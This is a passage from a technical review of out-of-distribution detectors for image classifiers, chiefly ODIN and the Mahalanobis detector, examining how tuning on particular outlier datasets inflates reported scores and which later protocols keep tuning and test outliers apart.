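In the step-by-step experiment on the Mahalanobis detector with the CIFAR-10 ResNet and SVHN, the plain score, which needs no outliers, had a TNR95 of 54.5%. Adding the perturbation and the extra layers raised this to 96.4% when they were tuned on SVHN and to 75.8% when they were tuned on adversarial images. Tuning on adversarial images therefore gave about half the improvement that tuning on SVHN did.

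At least on this pairing, ODIN's advantage over the plain Mahalanobis score came from the tuning data. ODIN's TNR95 was 32 points above the plain score's when ODIN was tuned on SVHN images. In the fairer comparison, with ODIN tuned only on adversarial images, its TNR95 is 40.3%, 14 points below the plain score's.

With the CIFAR-10 DenseNet and TinyImageNet as the outlier dataset, the Mahalanobis detector's score fell only from 95.0% to 94.9% when adversarial images replaced the real outliers in tuning. The published score therefore hardly depends on tuning with TinyImageNet.

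With the CIFAR-100 ResNet, the detector's score on LSUN fell from 90.9% to 56.6% when it was tuned on adversarial images instead of LSUN images. This shows that LSUN images were much better tuning data than adversarial ones, but not that knowing the exact outlier set mattered much. Photographs from TinyImageNet might have worked nearly as well as LSUN. Lee and colleagues did not publish that test or any equivalent of ODIN's cross-dataset tables.

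### How the loss varies by dataset, network and detector

Both detectors lost the most when SVHN supplied the test outliers. On those four pairings, the Mahalanobis detector lost an average of 23 points and ODIN lost 36, while on the other 14, each lost an average of about four points. ODIN's own tables are therefore less reassuring, because they have no results for SVHN.

When SVHN was the training data instead, neither detector lost more than 4.3 points on any pairing. This is a good sign for the Mahalanobis detector, which still rejected at least 94% of the outliers. ODIN's small loss is weaker evidence, because it never led the baseline by more than 4.3 points on these pairings, even when the team tuned it on the test dataset.

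How far a score falls can depend as much on the network as on the tuning data. On CIFAR-100 with LSUN as the outliers, the Mahalanobis detector had a TNR95 of 91.4% with the DenseNet and 90.9% with the ResNet when tuned on LSUN. When tuned on adversarial images, it stayed at 91.4% with the DenseNet but dropped to 56.6% with the ResNet. This difference could not have been predicted from the LSUN-tuned scores alone.

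The detector with the larger drop also varies. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet with SVHN, ODIN lost 46 points and the Mahalanobis detector lost 21. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet with LSUN, ODIN lost 14 and the Mahalanobis detector lost 34.

The Mahalanobis detector could keep its lead over the baseline in TNR95 and still fall behind in AUPR-in, which Lee and colleagues also report. AUPR-in is the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of accepted images that are in-distribution) against the share of in-distribution images accepted. A few outliers with very high scores can lower it a lot. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet with LSUN as the outlier dataset, tuning on adversarial images reduced the detector's AUPR-in from 98.4% to 70.3%, below the baseline's 77.6%. With TinyImageNet, it fell from 98.2% to 76.8%, below the baseline's 79.7%. Some outliers must therefore have scored higher than many real CIFAR-100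 photographs. Badly chosen layer weights can cause this, as in the earlier invented example where a scene outscored a photograph from the training distribution. The paper's statement that the detector still beats the baseline "consistently" is true of TNR95 and AUROC but not of AUPR-in.

Changing the tuning data affects the Mahalanobis detector's headline result much more than ODIN's. ODIN's FPR95 on TinyImageNet (crop) stays at 4.3% with five of the six other tuning sets and rises only to 6.6% with LSUN (crop), compared with a baseline of 34.7%. The Mahalanobis detector's headline TNR95 of 90.9%, against ODIN's 45.6%, comes from one of the five pairings with large losses. With adversarial tuning for both detectors, TNR95 falls to 56.6% for the Mahalanobis detector and 31.6% for ODIN, reducing the lead from 45 points to 25.

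The papers also share two tests of ODIN, both with a CIFAR-10 DenseNet and shrunk photographs. When Lee and colleagues tuned on real outliers, their results correspond to an FPR95 of 7.6% on TinyImageNet and 3.8% on LSUN, nearly the same as the 7.5% and 3.8% in the ODIN paper's main results. Tuning on adversarial images raised these to 12.9% and 7.1%. When Liang and colleagues tuned on LSUN (crop), they got 14.9% and 10.4%. The comparison is rough because the two teams searched different grids, but on both tests, tuning on a poorly matched set of real photographs gave worse results than tuning on adversarial images.

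## What did independent re-evaluations find?

The original papers tried other tuning data only on their own networks and a few related outlier sets. Between 2019 and 2021, four other groups ran wider tests. Three also proposed their own detectors, which gave them a reason to look for weaknesses in ODIN or the Mahalanobis detector. The fourth, Shafaei and colleagues, proposed only a way of testing.

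### OD-test

An ordinary evaluation uses two datasets, one in-distribution and one of outliers. The protocol of Shafaei and colleagues, called OD-test, adds a third, so that the tuning outliers and the test outliers come from different sources. It has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the in-distribution training images.
2. Take one outlier set for tuning. Choose the settings, including the threshold, that best separate it from the in-distribution validation images.
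3. Keep those settings and measure accuracy on the in-distribution test images against each of the other outlier sets in turn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with every outlier set as the tuning set, and average all the accuracies.

For ODIN, step 2 is a grid search over $T$ and $\varepsilon$ in the range that Liang and colleagues suggested. Both classes count equally in the accuracy, so random guessing gives 50%.

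The team used six datasets as in-distribution data: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and STL-10 (larger photographs of mostly the same objects as CIFAR-10). The same six served as outliers for one another, along with NotMNIST (printed letters) and two kinds of noise. This gives 48 possible pairs, but the team used 46, probably leaving out CIFAR-10 with STL-10 in both directions because they share nine of their ten classes. In that case, four of the in-distribution datasets have eight outlier sets each, so there are 8 × 7 = 56 ways per dataset to choose one outlier set for tuning and another for testing. The other two have seven outlier sets each, which gives 42 ways per dataset. The total is 308 triplets of an in-distribution dataset, a tuning set and a test set.

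The team ran the two-dataset evaluation on the 46 pairs and OD-test on the 308 triplets. The 68% accuracy given earlier for a plain binary classifier is its average over the triplets. If the classifier still accepted almost every in-distribution image, that average means it caught only about 36% of the unfamiliar outliers.

ODIN performed best on high-dimensional images, but the methods' average accuracies there ranged from only 60% to 78%. ODIN had no advantage on small, simple images such as MNIST, where a method that only measured raw-pixel distance to the nearest training image did as well as the others or better. Across all the datasets, this method also beat the maximum softmax probability.

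On average, ODIN and the baseline both detected outliers better with a VGG network than with a ResNet, although ResNets classified images better. The choice of network affected ODIN less than it affected the baseline.

These results support the criticism of same-dataset tuning in general, but they are weaker evidence about the two disputed detectors. OD-test did not include the Mahalanobis detector or use SVHN or LSUN as outlier sets. The 308 triplets also recombine the same few datasets, so they amount to far fewer than 308 independent tests. The average gives every tuning set equal weight, so random noise counts as much as photographs, even though someone with a CIFAR-100 classifier might well tune ODIN on photographs.

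### A threshold that does not transfer

The accuracy measured by OD-test can fall even if a detector scores every new outlier below every normal image. Suppose every CIFAR-10 photograph scores above 0.6, every handwritten digit in the tuning set scores below 0.2, and every scene in the test set scores between 0.4 and 0.5. Any threshold from 0.2 to 0.6 separates the tuning data perfectly. If the designer picks 0.3, the detector accepts all the scenes and its accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing. Its AUROC is still 100%, because every photograph scores higher than every scene.

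Part of the drop that Shafaei and colleagues measured may therefore come from the threshold rather than from settings such as $\varepsilon$. Even the maximum softmax probability can lose accuracy because of its threshold. A deployed detector needs a threshold, so this loss matters in practice, but setting the threshold on in-distribution images alone, as for FPR95, avoids it.

### ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector under cross-dataset tuning

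In *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019), Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani ran a version of OD-test that replaced accuracy with AUROC and included the Mahalanobis detector. They also tested their own cosine detector, which has no settings to tune on outliers. They trained a DenseNet and a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, five times each, and used 12 outlier sets for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100.

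The table gives AUROC for two of the outlier sets. For ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, the first number comes from same-dataset tuning and the second is the average over all the other tuning sets. (The caption in the supplement says that its rows name the tuning set. But the baseline's figures in each row match those for the same dataset as test outliers, so the rows evidently name the test set.)

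| Network and training data | Test outliers | Baseline | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 90.3% | 95.1% → 89.8% | 98.9% → 82.9% | 99.1% |
| | TinyImageNet (resize) | 92.7% | 97.2% → 96.4% | 98.9% → 93.0% | 98.8% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 77.4% | 91.6% → 80.2% | 96.5% → 68.9% | 96.9% |
| | TinyImageNet (resize) | 77.1% | 88.1% → 86.1% | 96.8% → 75.3% | 97.8% |
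| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.4% | 93.3% → 90.5% | 99.3% → 98.6% | 99.5% |
| | TinyImageNet (resize) | 89.2% | 90.6% → 89.4% | 99.2% → 97.0% | 97.7% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 79.8% | 93.5% → 83.1% | 98.0% → 86.7% | 97.5% |
| | TinyImageNet (resize) | 76.7% | 86.3% → 84.6% | 97.8% → 88.3% | 95.8% |

ODIN loses at most 2 points on TinyImageNet and between 3 and 11 on SVHN. The Mahalanobis detector loses between less than 1 point, with the Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, and 28 points, with the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100.

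Results varied widely around these averages. For the CIFAR-10 DenseNet with SVHN as the test outliers, the Mahalanobis detector's average of 82.9% has a standard deviation of 27.9 points over the tuning sets and training runs. Since AUROC can't exceed 100%, a spread this large means at least one combination scored below 40%, which is worse than guessing. The best tuning set also depended on the test outliers. With the Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, tuning on iSUN, shrunk LSUN or Gaussian noise worked best for detecting shrunk TinyImageNet photographs, while tuning on handwritten digits or printed letters worked best for detecting clothing from FashionMNIST.

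The Mahalanobis detector sometimes did worse than the baseline even when the team tuned it on the same outlier dataset used for testing. When they tuned and tested it on Food-101, a dataset of meal photographs, its AUROC with the CIFAR-10 DenseNet was 80.4%, against 89.9% for the baseline. With CIFAR-100, the figures were 67.1% and 84.4%. A poor match between tuning and test outliers can't explain these lower scores.

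### The black frame in the cropped images

While preparing these tests, Techapanurak and colleagues found that every cropped image in the files released with ODIN had a black frame two pixels wide. They suspected a mistake and repeated their experiments without the frame. ODIN's headline result used one of these cropped sets, TinyImageNet (crop), as outliers for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10.

For this pair, the team reported accuracy at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, which converts directly to FPR95. For all the figures below, tuning used the same outlier dataset as testing and was done separately for each version of the images.

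| Detector | FPR95 with the frame | FPR95 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 37.3% | 45.9% |
| ODIN | 5.8% | 17.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 24.0% | 13.3% |

With the frame, the first two rows come close to the 34.7% and 4.3% in the ODIN paper. Removing the frame roughly triples ODIN's error and reverses the order of ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, although ODIN's lead over the baseline shrinks only from 31 points to 29. This artefact in the test images therefore affects ODIN's headline score much more than any change of tuning set did in the ODIN paper's tables, where FPR95 on this outlier set never rose above 6.6%.

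If Liang and colleagues used the same files, the frame may also explain why they measured the two cropped sets as almost equally far from CIFAR-100, and much farther from it than the shrunk sets. It doesn't explain why cropped LSUN needed a different $\varepsilon$, since cropped TinyImageNet had the frame too.

### Tuning on house numbers and tuning on photographs

Kamoi and Kobayashi tuned the Mahalanobis detector on one outlier set and tested it on others. Their results for individual tuning sets show where the detector's large losses come from. The table gives AUROC for the networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

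| Network and training data | LSUN test, tuned on LSUN | LSUN test, tuned on TinyImageNet | LSUN test, tuned on SVHN | SVHN test, tuned on SVHN | SVHN test, tuned on LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 98.4% | 98.3% | 97.9% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 97.9% | 97.9% | 68.8% | 97.1% | 92.0% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.1% | 99.1% | 96.1% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 98.2% | 98.4% | 43.4% | 98.4% | 92.5% |

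The last row helps show whether the Mahalanobis detector's headline result, on LSUN, depended on tuning with LSUN itself or just with some real photographs. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that tuning on TinyImageNet worked just as well as tuning on LSUN, so knowing the exact outlier set contributed almost nothing to that result, at least by AUROC. Having photographs of roughly the right kind mattered a great deal, because when they tuned on SVHN, the detector gave LSUN scenes higher scores than CIFAR-100 photographs more often than not.

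Tuning on scene photographs (LSUN) and testing on house numbers (SVHN) worked much better than the reverse. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet, tuning on LSUN instead of SVHN lowered the score on the SVHN test by six points, while tuning on SVHN instead of LSUN lowered the score on the LSUN test by 55 points. One possible reason is a negative layer weight, like the one in the earlier invented example, which helps detect plain house numbers but hurts detection of cluttered scenes.

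ODIN had the same weakness. On LSUN, its AUROC with the CIFAR-100 ResNet fell from 85.6% to 51.7% when it was tuned on SVHN outliers. With the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, it again fell less, from 99.2% to 94.1%.

The choice of tuning set made little difference for the networks trained on SVHN. With these networks, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of at least 98.6% on every cross-dataset test. Lee and colleagues saw the same stability when they tuned on adversarial images.

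Extra flexibility sometimes improved transfer. When Kamoi and Kobayashi added ODIN's score to the regression's inputs and tuned on SVHN, AUROC on LSUN rose from 86.1% to 98.4% with the CIFAR-10 ResNet, but only from 43.4% to 51.9% with the CIFAR-100 ResNet. Shafaei and colleagues' finding that more flexible methods transfer worse is therefore a tendency that a useful extra input can outweigh.

They also repeated Lee and colleagues' tuning on adversarial images, and one result does not match. They got an AUROC of 67.5% for the CIFAR-10 ResNet with SVHN. Lee and colleagues' TNR95 for that pairing was 75.8%, which means 95% of the in-distribution images scored higher than 75.8% of the outliers. Their AUROC must therefore have been at least 0.95 × 0.758, or 72%. Evidently, the regression can give different results when different groups use the same method and datasets.

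### Sixteen pairs without a consistent winner

*No True State-of-the-Art?* compares the detectors on 16 pairs of datasets, using a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN. The outlier sets include celebrity faces and STL-10 as well as the usual ones. The team trained the networks once on all the training images and once on a tenth of them, and used two ways of choosing settings:

- Without outliers, it fixed $\varepsilon$ at 0 for both detectors and $T$ at 1000 for ODIN.
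- With outliers, it tried every setting in a grid on the test pair itself and reported the best. This is oracle tuning, so these scores are upper limits.

In both cases the Mahalanobis detector used only the penultimate layer, so it had no layer weights to fit. The table averages the published AUROC values over the 16 pairs.

| Detector | All training data, no outliers | All training data, oracle | A tenth of the data, no outliers | A tenth of the data, oracle |
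|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.4% | 88.4% | 77.2% | 77.2% |
| ODIN | 88.5% | 90.7% | 77.8% | 84.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 89.9% | 92.0% | 77.6% | 81.2% |

Without outliers to tune on, ODIN is temperature scaling alone, and on average it barely improves on the baseline. In the ODIN paper's CIFAR-10 results, by contrast, temperature scaling accounted for most of the improvement in FPR95.

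Oracle tuning added about two points on average for the networks trained on all the data, but much more for some pairs of datasets. With CIFAR-100 and SVHN, it raised ODIN from 81.2% to 96.2% and the Mahalanobis detector from 88.1% to 94.3%, putting ODIN ahead. With CIFAR-10 and LSUN, ODIN gained less than half a point.

Tuning helped most when training data were scarce. When the network was trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10 and the outliers came from SVHN, ODIN scored 55.5% without tuning, below the baseline's 60.5%, and 93.5% with oracle tuning. The best $\varepsilon$ was 0.05, over ten times the largest value in the original ODIN search, but it was 0 for the network trained on all of CIFAR-10. The team had found the same sensitivity to $\varepsilon$ with CIFAR-100, so it used $\varepsilon = 0$ when it had no outliers to tune on. *Simple and Effective Out-of-Distribution Detection via Cosine-based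 Softmax Loss* (2023) likewise states that detection is very sensitive to the size of the perturbation and that values suitable for every kind of outlier are hard to find.

When the detectors were tuned without outliers, none won on all 16 pairs. The Mahalanobis detector beat ODIN on 12 pairs with all the training data, but on only three with a tenth of it. The team attributes the drop to the difficulty of estimating a covariance matrix from few images. Under oracle tuning, the counts were 11 and six. The amount of training data therefore changed the ranking more than access to the test outliers did.

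Small differences in these results deserve little weight. Oracle-tuned ODIN scores 85.8% on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as the outliers, below the baseline's 86.7%. That should be impossible because this search grid also includes the baseline, so the search must have differed from its description.

Two artificial datasets in the paper show why no ranking of detectors can hold everywhere. Each has two classes of points in a plane, which a linear classifier separates perfectly. In the first, the outliers lie beyond one class, far from the boundary between the two. The classifier is more confident about them than about real members of the classes, so the maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 0%, while the distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 100%. In the second, the outliers lie close to the boundary, near a few stray training points. The maximum softmax probability then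 has an AUROC of 100%, and the distance 32.5%. Changing the tuning data would not help, since neither score has any settings besides the threshold.

### Why the studies rank the detectors differently

In Techapanurak and colleagues' results, changing the tuning data changed the detectors' rankings as well as their scores, but only for one of the networks. Leaving out the noise, digits, letters and clothing, they tested each network on 15 pairs of training data and photographic outliers. With the DenseNet, the Mahalanobis detector had a higher AUROC than ODIN on 11 of the 15 pairs when both were tuned on the test outlier dataset, and on none when scores were averaged over the other tuning sets. With the Wide ResNet, it led on all 15 pairs under same-dataset tuning and on 14 under the average. The DenseNet results alone suggest that the Mahalanobis detector's lead came from knowing the outliers,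 but the Wide ResNet results suggest that most of it did not.

The cosine detector's rank could change too, although its own scores could not. On both CIFAR-100 tests in the table for the Wide ResNet, it trails the Mahalanobis detector under same-dataset tuning and leads it by between seven and 11 points under cross-dataset tuning. (It requires a modified network, so this comparison isn't between two scores from the same classifier.)

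Kamoi and Kobayashi found less change in the ranking of ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector. When they tuned both on the first outlier set for each network (SVHN or CIFAR-10), the Mahalanobis detector still beat ODIN on 11 of 12 tests, including all those with a DenseNet. The range of $\varepsilon$ probably explains part of the disagreement. Their search for ODIN's settings, like Lee and colleagues', allowed values up to 0.2, while the original ODIN procedure, which Techapanurak and colleagues followed, stopped at 0.004. A narrow range limits how much tuning on the wrong outliers can hurt ODIN, so its robustness depends partly on which values were chosen for the search beforehand.

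The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. For the CIFAR-10 DenseNet with SVHN, averaged over the other tuning sets, Techapanurak and colleagues' results give:

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 90.3% | 57.3% |
| ODIN | 89.8% | 41.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 82.9% | 31.7% |

The Mahalanobis detector is the worst of the three by AUROC and the best by FPR95, probably because a few tuning sets made it rank nearly all the house numbers above the CIFAR-10 photographs. Such failures can pull AUROC close to 0%, far below the 50% of guessing, but FPR95 can't rise above 100%, which is only five points worse than guessing. They therefore lower the average AUROC more than they raise the average FPR95. An operator who happened to use one of the better tuning sets would have had a good detector by either measure, but couldn't have told from the tuning score which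 sets those were.

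## Can a detector be tuned on outliers of a different kind?

Researchers can commit to a tuning set before seeing the test outliers, even if they can't tell which set will work best. In several protocols, they tune on real or constructed outliers, use the resulting settings for every test, and try to keep the tuning and test outliers different in kind. Some hold back whole datasets for the test, while others hold back classes or ways of producing an outlier.

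### One tuning set for every test

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Using an Ensemble of Self Supervised Leave-out Classifiers* (Vyas, Jammalamadaka and colleagues, 2018) tunes on iSUN alone and tests on the other six outlier sets from the ODIN paper. The revised ODIN paper uses iSUN in the same way. This protocol keeps whole datasets out of tuning and needs one search per network instead of seven.

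Their detector is an ensemble of five networks. They divide the training classes into five parts, and each network learns to classify images from four parts and to spread its probabilities more evenly for images from the fifth. At test time they average the networks' scores, using temperature scaling and a perturbation much like ODIN's. They use the left-out classes as outliers during training and choose the settings using iSUN.

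The team used iSUN for many decisions. On a CIFAR-100 DenseNet, they compared different numbers of networks, training losses, scores, and values of $T$ and $\varepsilon$ by how well each version detected iSUN. Raising $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.002 cut FPR95 on iSUN from 53.5% to 23.0%. After every pass through the training data, they also used tuning outliers to decide which version of each network to save.

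The table gives FPR95 for a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. ODIN's figures come from its original paper, which tuned the detector on the same outlier dataset used to test it. The last column gives the mean and standard deviation over five random splits of the classes.

| Test outliers | ODIN, tuned on each test set | Ensemble, tuned on iSUN | Ensemble, five divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet (crop) | 43.9% | 9.2% | 10.4% ± 2.2 |
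| TinyImageNet (resize) | 55.9% | 24.5% | 29.8% ± 5.1 |
| LSUN (crop) | 39.6% | 14.2% | 15.5% ± 1.4 |
| LSUN (resize) | 56.5% | 16.5% | 22.5% ± 6.1 |
| Uniform noise | 0.1% | 99.9% | 47.7% ± 47.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.0% | 98.3% | 67.5% ± 44.3 |

On photographs, the ensemble beats ODIN by a wide margin even though ODIN's designers had tuned on each test set. A detector can therefore do well without separate tuning, at least on outliers that resemble its tuning set. (The gain comes from a new training method and five networks, so it doesn't show how ODIN itself would do when tuned on iSUN.)

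The ensemble in the third column accepts nearly all the noise. The large standard deviations mean that some divisions of the classes produced a detector that caught most of the noise, while others produced one that caught almost none. Results on LSUN varied much less, so someone who saw a good score on iSUN would probably not have expected the failures on noise.

Tuning this way takes little compute, but the ensemble requires training five networks and running all of them on every image. Vyas and colleagues list the need for an outlier set as a remaining limitation.

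### Separate outliers for training, tuning and testing

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, use outliers for training as well as tuning, and keep both apart from the test outliers. Their method, Outlier Exposure, takes a trained classifier and trains it further to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i(x')\right]$$

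The first term is the ordinary classification loss on in-distribution images $x$ with labels $y$. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, is smallest when the classifier gives all $N$ classes the same probability on the training outliers $x'$. Training with this term lowers the maximum softmax probability on those outliers, and the hope is that it also does so on outliers absent from training.

For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the three groups of outliers are:

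- Training outliers: 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small pictures from the web, without the images that appear in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.
- Tuning outliers: uniform noise, and CIFAR-10 images altered in six ways. The team averaged two images (by arithmetic or geometric mean), shuffled 16 patches of an image, added speckle noise, shifted and reordered the colour channels, or inverted colours.
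- Test outliers: Gaussian noise, Rademacher noise (every value is −1 or 1), computer-generated blobs, textures, SVHN, two sets of scenes (Places365 and LSUN) and CIFAR-100.

The team used the tuning outliers only to choose $\lambda$, which they set to 0.5 for all their image experiments, across five in-distribution datasets. A single value shared by so many tests can't contain much information about any one of them. The team also required that $\lambda$ have a negligible effect on classification accuracy. They contrast their approach with ODIN, whose settings they describe as "tailored to each source of anomalies".

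Outlier Exposure raised the average AUROC of the maximum softmax probability across the eight test sets from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100. Two of the test sets, Gaussian and Rademacher noise, resemble the uniform noise used for tuning. Most of the gain remains without them, falling from 8.5 to 7.3 points on CIFAR-10 and from 14.8 to 12.3 on CIFAR-100.

The training outliers are harder to keep separate from the test outliers. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are subsets of the Tiny Images collection, so deleting their images from the training outliers removes duplicates but leaves other images from the same source. But sharing a source didn't always help much. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the test outliers, AUROC rose only from 75.4% to 75.7%, the smallest gain on any of the eight sets.

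Constructed outliers that are good enough for choosing $\lambda$ can be poor training data. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise as training outliers, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting new outliers. Detection also improved when the training outliers were more varied. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the area under the precision-recall curve (with outliers as the positive class) averaged 78.5% with ten CIFAR-100 classes as the training outliers and 85.1% with 30, and adding more classes barely helped.

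They also retrained a rival method from *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers*, which was originally tuned separately for each outlier set. With default settings and one network for all tests, the method raised AUROC by only 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on CIFAR-100. They didn't run a separately tuned version for comparison, so these figures don't measure how much the original tuning contributed.

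Outlier Exposure requires a large outside dataset and ten more passes through the training data. On CIFAR-10, it raised the classification error from 5.16% to 5.27%.

### Leaving out some of the training classes

A classifier's own training data can supply tuning outliers if designers remove some classes before training. Mondal and colleagues turned this into a general procedure:

1. Pick $M$ classes at random and train a copy of the network without them. Repeat this $N$ times with different picks.
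2. For each copy, draw $S$ tuning sets, using images from the remaining classes as in-distribution data and images from the removed classes as outliers.
3. Search for the detector settings with the lowest average error over all $N \times S$ combinations of a network copy and a tuning set.
4. Do the same for other values of $M$, compare the results on newly drawn tuning sets, and keep the settings for the best $M$.
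5. Use those settings with the original network, which was trained on all the classes.

If $N$ is 5 and the designers try three values of $M$, they have to train 15 extra networks just to choose the settings. Removing few classes gives little variety among the outliers, but removing many makes the copies unlike the network that the detector will be used with. That mismatch could be serious for ODIN, because its best $\varepsilon$ differs sharply between some networks.

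The removed classes come from the same collection as the rest, so their images have the same size, style and processing. The search therefore tunes the detector to separate familiar classes from closely related ones, rather than to pick up superficial differences between datasets. Mondal and colleagues hypothesise that a detector tuned on such hard cases will also catch easier outliers.

The ODIN team's experiment with 20 left-out classes of CIFAR-100 suggests that tuning on a different kind of outlier can fail. Tuning on those classes made ODIN nearly the same as the baseline, so an operator would have lost nearly all of its advantage in detecting photographs from TinyImageNet, LSUN or iSUN.

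The choice of which classes to leave out can also matter. When Vyas and colleagues divided the CIFAR-100 classes by hand so that each part contained a mixture of animals, vehicles and so on, their ensemble had an FPR95 of 40.2% on iSUN, compared with 23.0% when they divided the classes randomly. They used the classes for training, where the choice has more influence than in tuning, but Mondal and colleagues guard against the same problem by averaging over several random picks.

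### The fixed tuning sets of OpenOOD

Benchmarks can also prescribe which outliers everyone tunes on. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, released shared code and tests for 35 methods from outlier detection and related fields. For each setting, they tried only the five most common values and kept the one with the highest AUROC on the validation data.

When ImageNet was the in-distribution dataset, this validation data consisted of a random 10% of the ImageNet test images and a validation set from OpenImage-O, a collection of varied photographs. OpenImage-O was also one of the test sets, so the search was same-dataset tuning for OpenImage-O and cross-dataset tuning for the others, such as iNaturalist. Yang and colleagues say only that they chose the validation outliers based on "real-world practice".

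*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) added the stricter rule that the tuning and test outliers may not share any classes. It also divided the test outliers into "near" sets, which are harder to detect, and "far" sets, which are easier.

| | CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution images for tuning | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Tuning outliers | 1,000 images from 20 TinyImageNet classes | 1,763 OpenImage-O images |
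| Near test outliers | the other CIFAR dataset, the rest of TinyImageNet | SSB-hard, NINCO |
| Far test outliers | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | iNaturalist, Textures, the rest of OpenImage-O |

(SSB-hard consists of images from 980 further ImageNet categories, and NINCO is a smaller set that its creators checked by hand.)

The team justifies the rule by saying that the ODIN and Mahalanobis papers chose settings using test samples. Strictly speaking, those papers used images from the test datasets other than the ones they tested on, but the rule would exclude those too.

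In the 2022 version, methods that need training outliers took them from the TinyImageNet training set, and TinyImageNet was also a test set. According to Zhang and colleagues, the overlap in classes turned outlier detection into ordinary supervised classification. The new version takes its training outliers for CIFAR from 597 other ImageNet classes.

The rule is easy to follow for a detector like ODIN. Designers run one search per network, pick the setting with the best AUROC, and use it on every test set. The table gives AUROC for the near and far groups under this protocol.

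| In-distribution data | Baseline, near / far | ODIN, near / far | Mahalanobis, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% / 90.7% | 82.9% / 88.0% | 84.2% / 89.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% / 77.8% | 79.9% / 79.3% | 58.7% / 69.4% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 83.3% / 90.1% | 80.3% / 91.7% | 61.9% / 74.7% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 76.0% / 85.2% | 74.8% / 89.5% | 55.4% / 74.3% |

ODIN beats the maximum softmax probability only on far outliers, and only for three of the four datasets. The Mahalanobis detector never beats the maximum softmax probability, and an ensemble version of it does even worse. Both original papers reported much better results, but the tuning data are not the only difference. The networks also differ, and Zhang and colleagues left out the shrunk LSUN and TinyImageNet images because visible artefacts made them too easy to detect.

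ODIN's result on near outliers for CIFAR-10 probably also depends on which values were searched. A search that included $T=1$ and $\varepsilon=0$ could have chosen the baseline, which scores five points higher. Half of these near outliers are TinyImageNet photographs much like the tuning outliers, so the baseline should have scored higher in tuning too.

### A schedule for four outlier sets

An evaluation with a single tuning set tests only one choice of tuning data. With outlier sets of several types, designers can tune on all but one type, test on the remaining type, and repeat this for each type.

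Suppose the four sets are SVHN (house numbers), TinyImageNet (objects), and LSUN and iSUN (both scenes). They form three types, so the schedule needs three tuning searches. It needs four test runs because LSUN and iSUN are left out of tuning together but tested separately. The error rates are invented.

| Type left out | Tuning outliers | FPR95 on the test outliers | Average for the type |
|---|---|---|---|
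| House numbers | TinyImageNet, LSUN, iSUN | SVHN 40% | 40% |
| Objects | SVHN, LSUN, iSUN | TinyImageNet 20% | 20% |
| Scenes | SVHN, TinyImageNet | LSUN 10%, iSUN 14% | 12% |

The final score is the average over the three types, 24%. Averaging over the four sets would give 21%, because scenes would count twice.

The searches should weight the types equally too. Let $\bar e_g(\theta)$ be the FPR95 of setting $\theta$ averaged over the sets of type $g$, and let there be $G$ types. Then the setting for the run that leaves out type $g$, and the final score, are

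$$\theta_{-g} = \arg\min_{\theta}\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{h\neq g}\bar e_h(\theta), \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\bar e_g(\theta_{-g})$$

When house numbers are left out, for example, TinyImageNet gets half the weight in the search, and LSUN and iSUN get a quarter each.

ODIN requires modest extra computation. Its original grid has 210 combinations, so measuring each one on held-out images from all four sets takes 840 measurements, which all three searches can reuse. For each search, the Mahalanobis detector needs a newly fitted regression, and a method that trains the network on these outliers needs a new network. OD-test, which tunes on one set at a time, would take four searches and twelve test runs.

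The three searches may choose three different settings, so the 24% describes the tuning procedure rather than any one detector. To get a detector they can use, the designers would run the search once more on all four sets. The 24% then estimates that detector's error on a new type of outlier, although the estimate is based on only three types.

If the designers count LSUN and iSUN as separate types, they need four searches, and the tuning data includes each scene dataset when the other is the test set. Suppose this lowers FPR95 to 5% on LSUN and 7% on iSUN. The reported average would then be 18% instead of 24%, with the same detector and the same images.

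### What counts as a different kind of outlier

There is no agreed measure of how different two outlier sets are. In each of these protocols, some tuning outliers are close to some test outliers.

| Protocol | What separates tuning from test outliers | Closest match between them |
|---|---|---|
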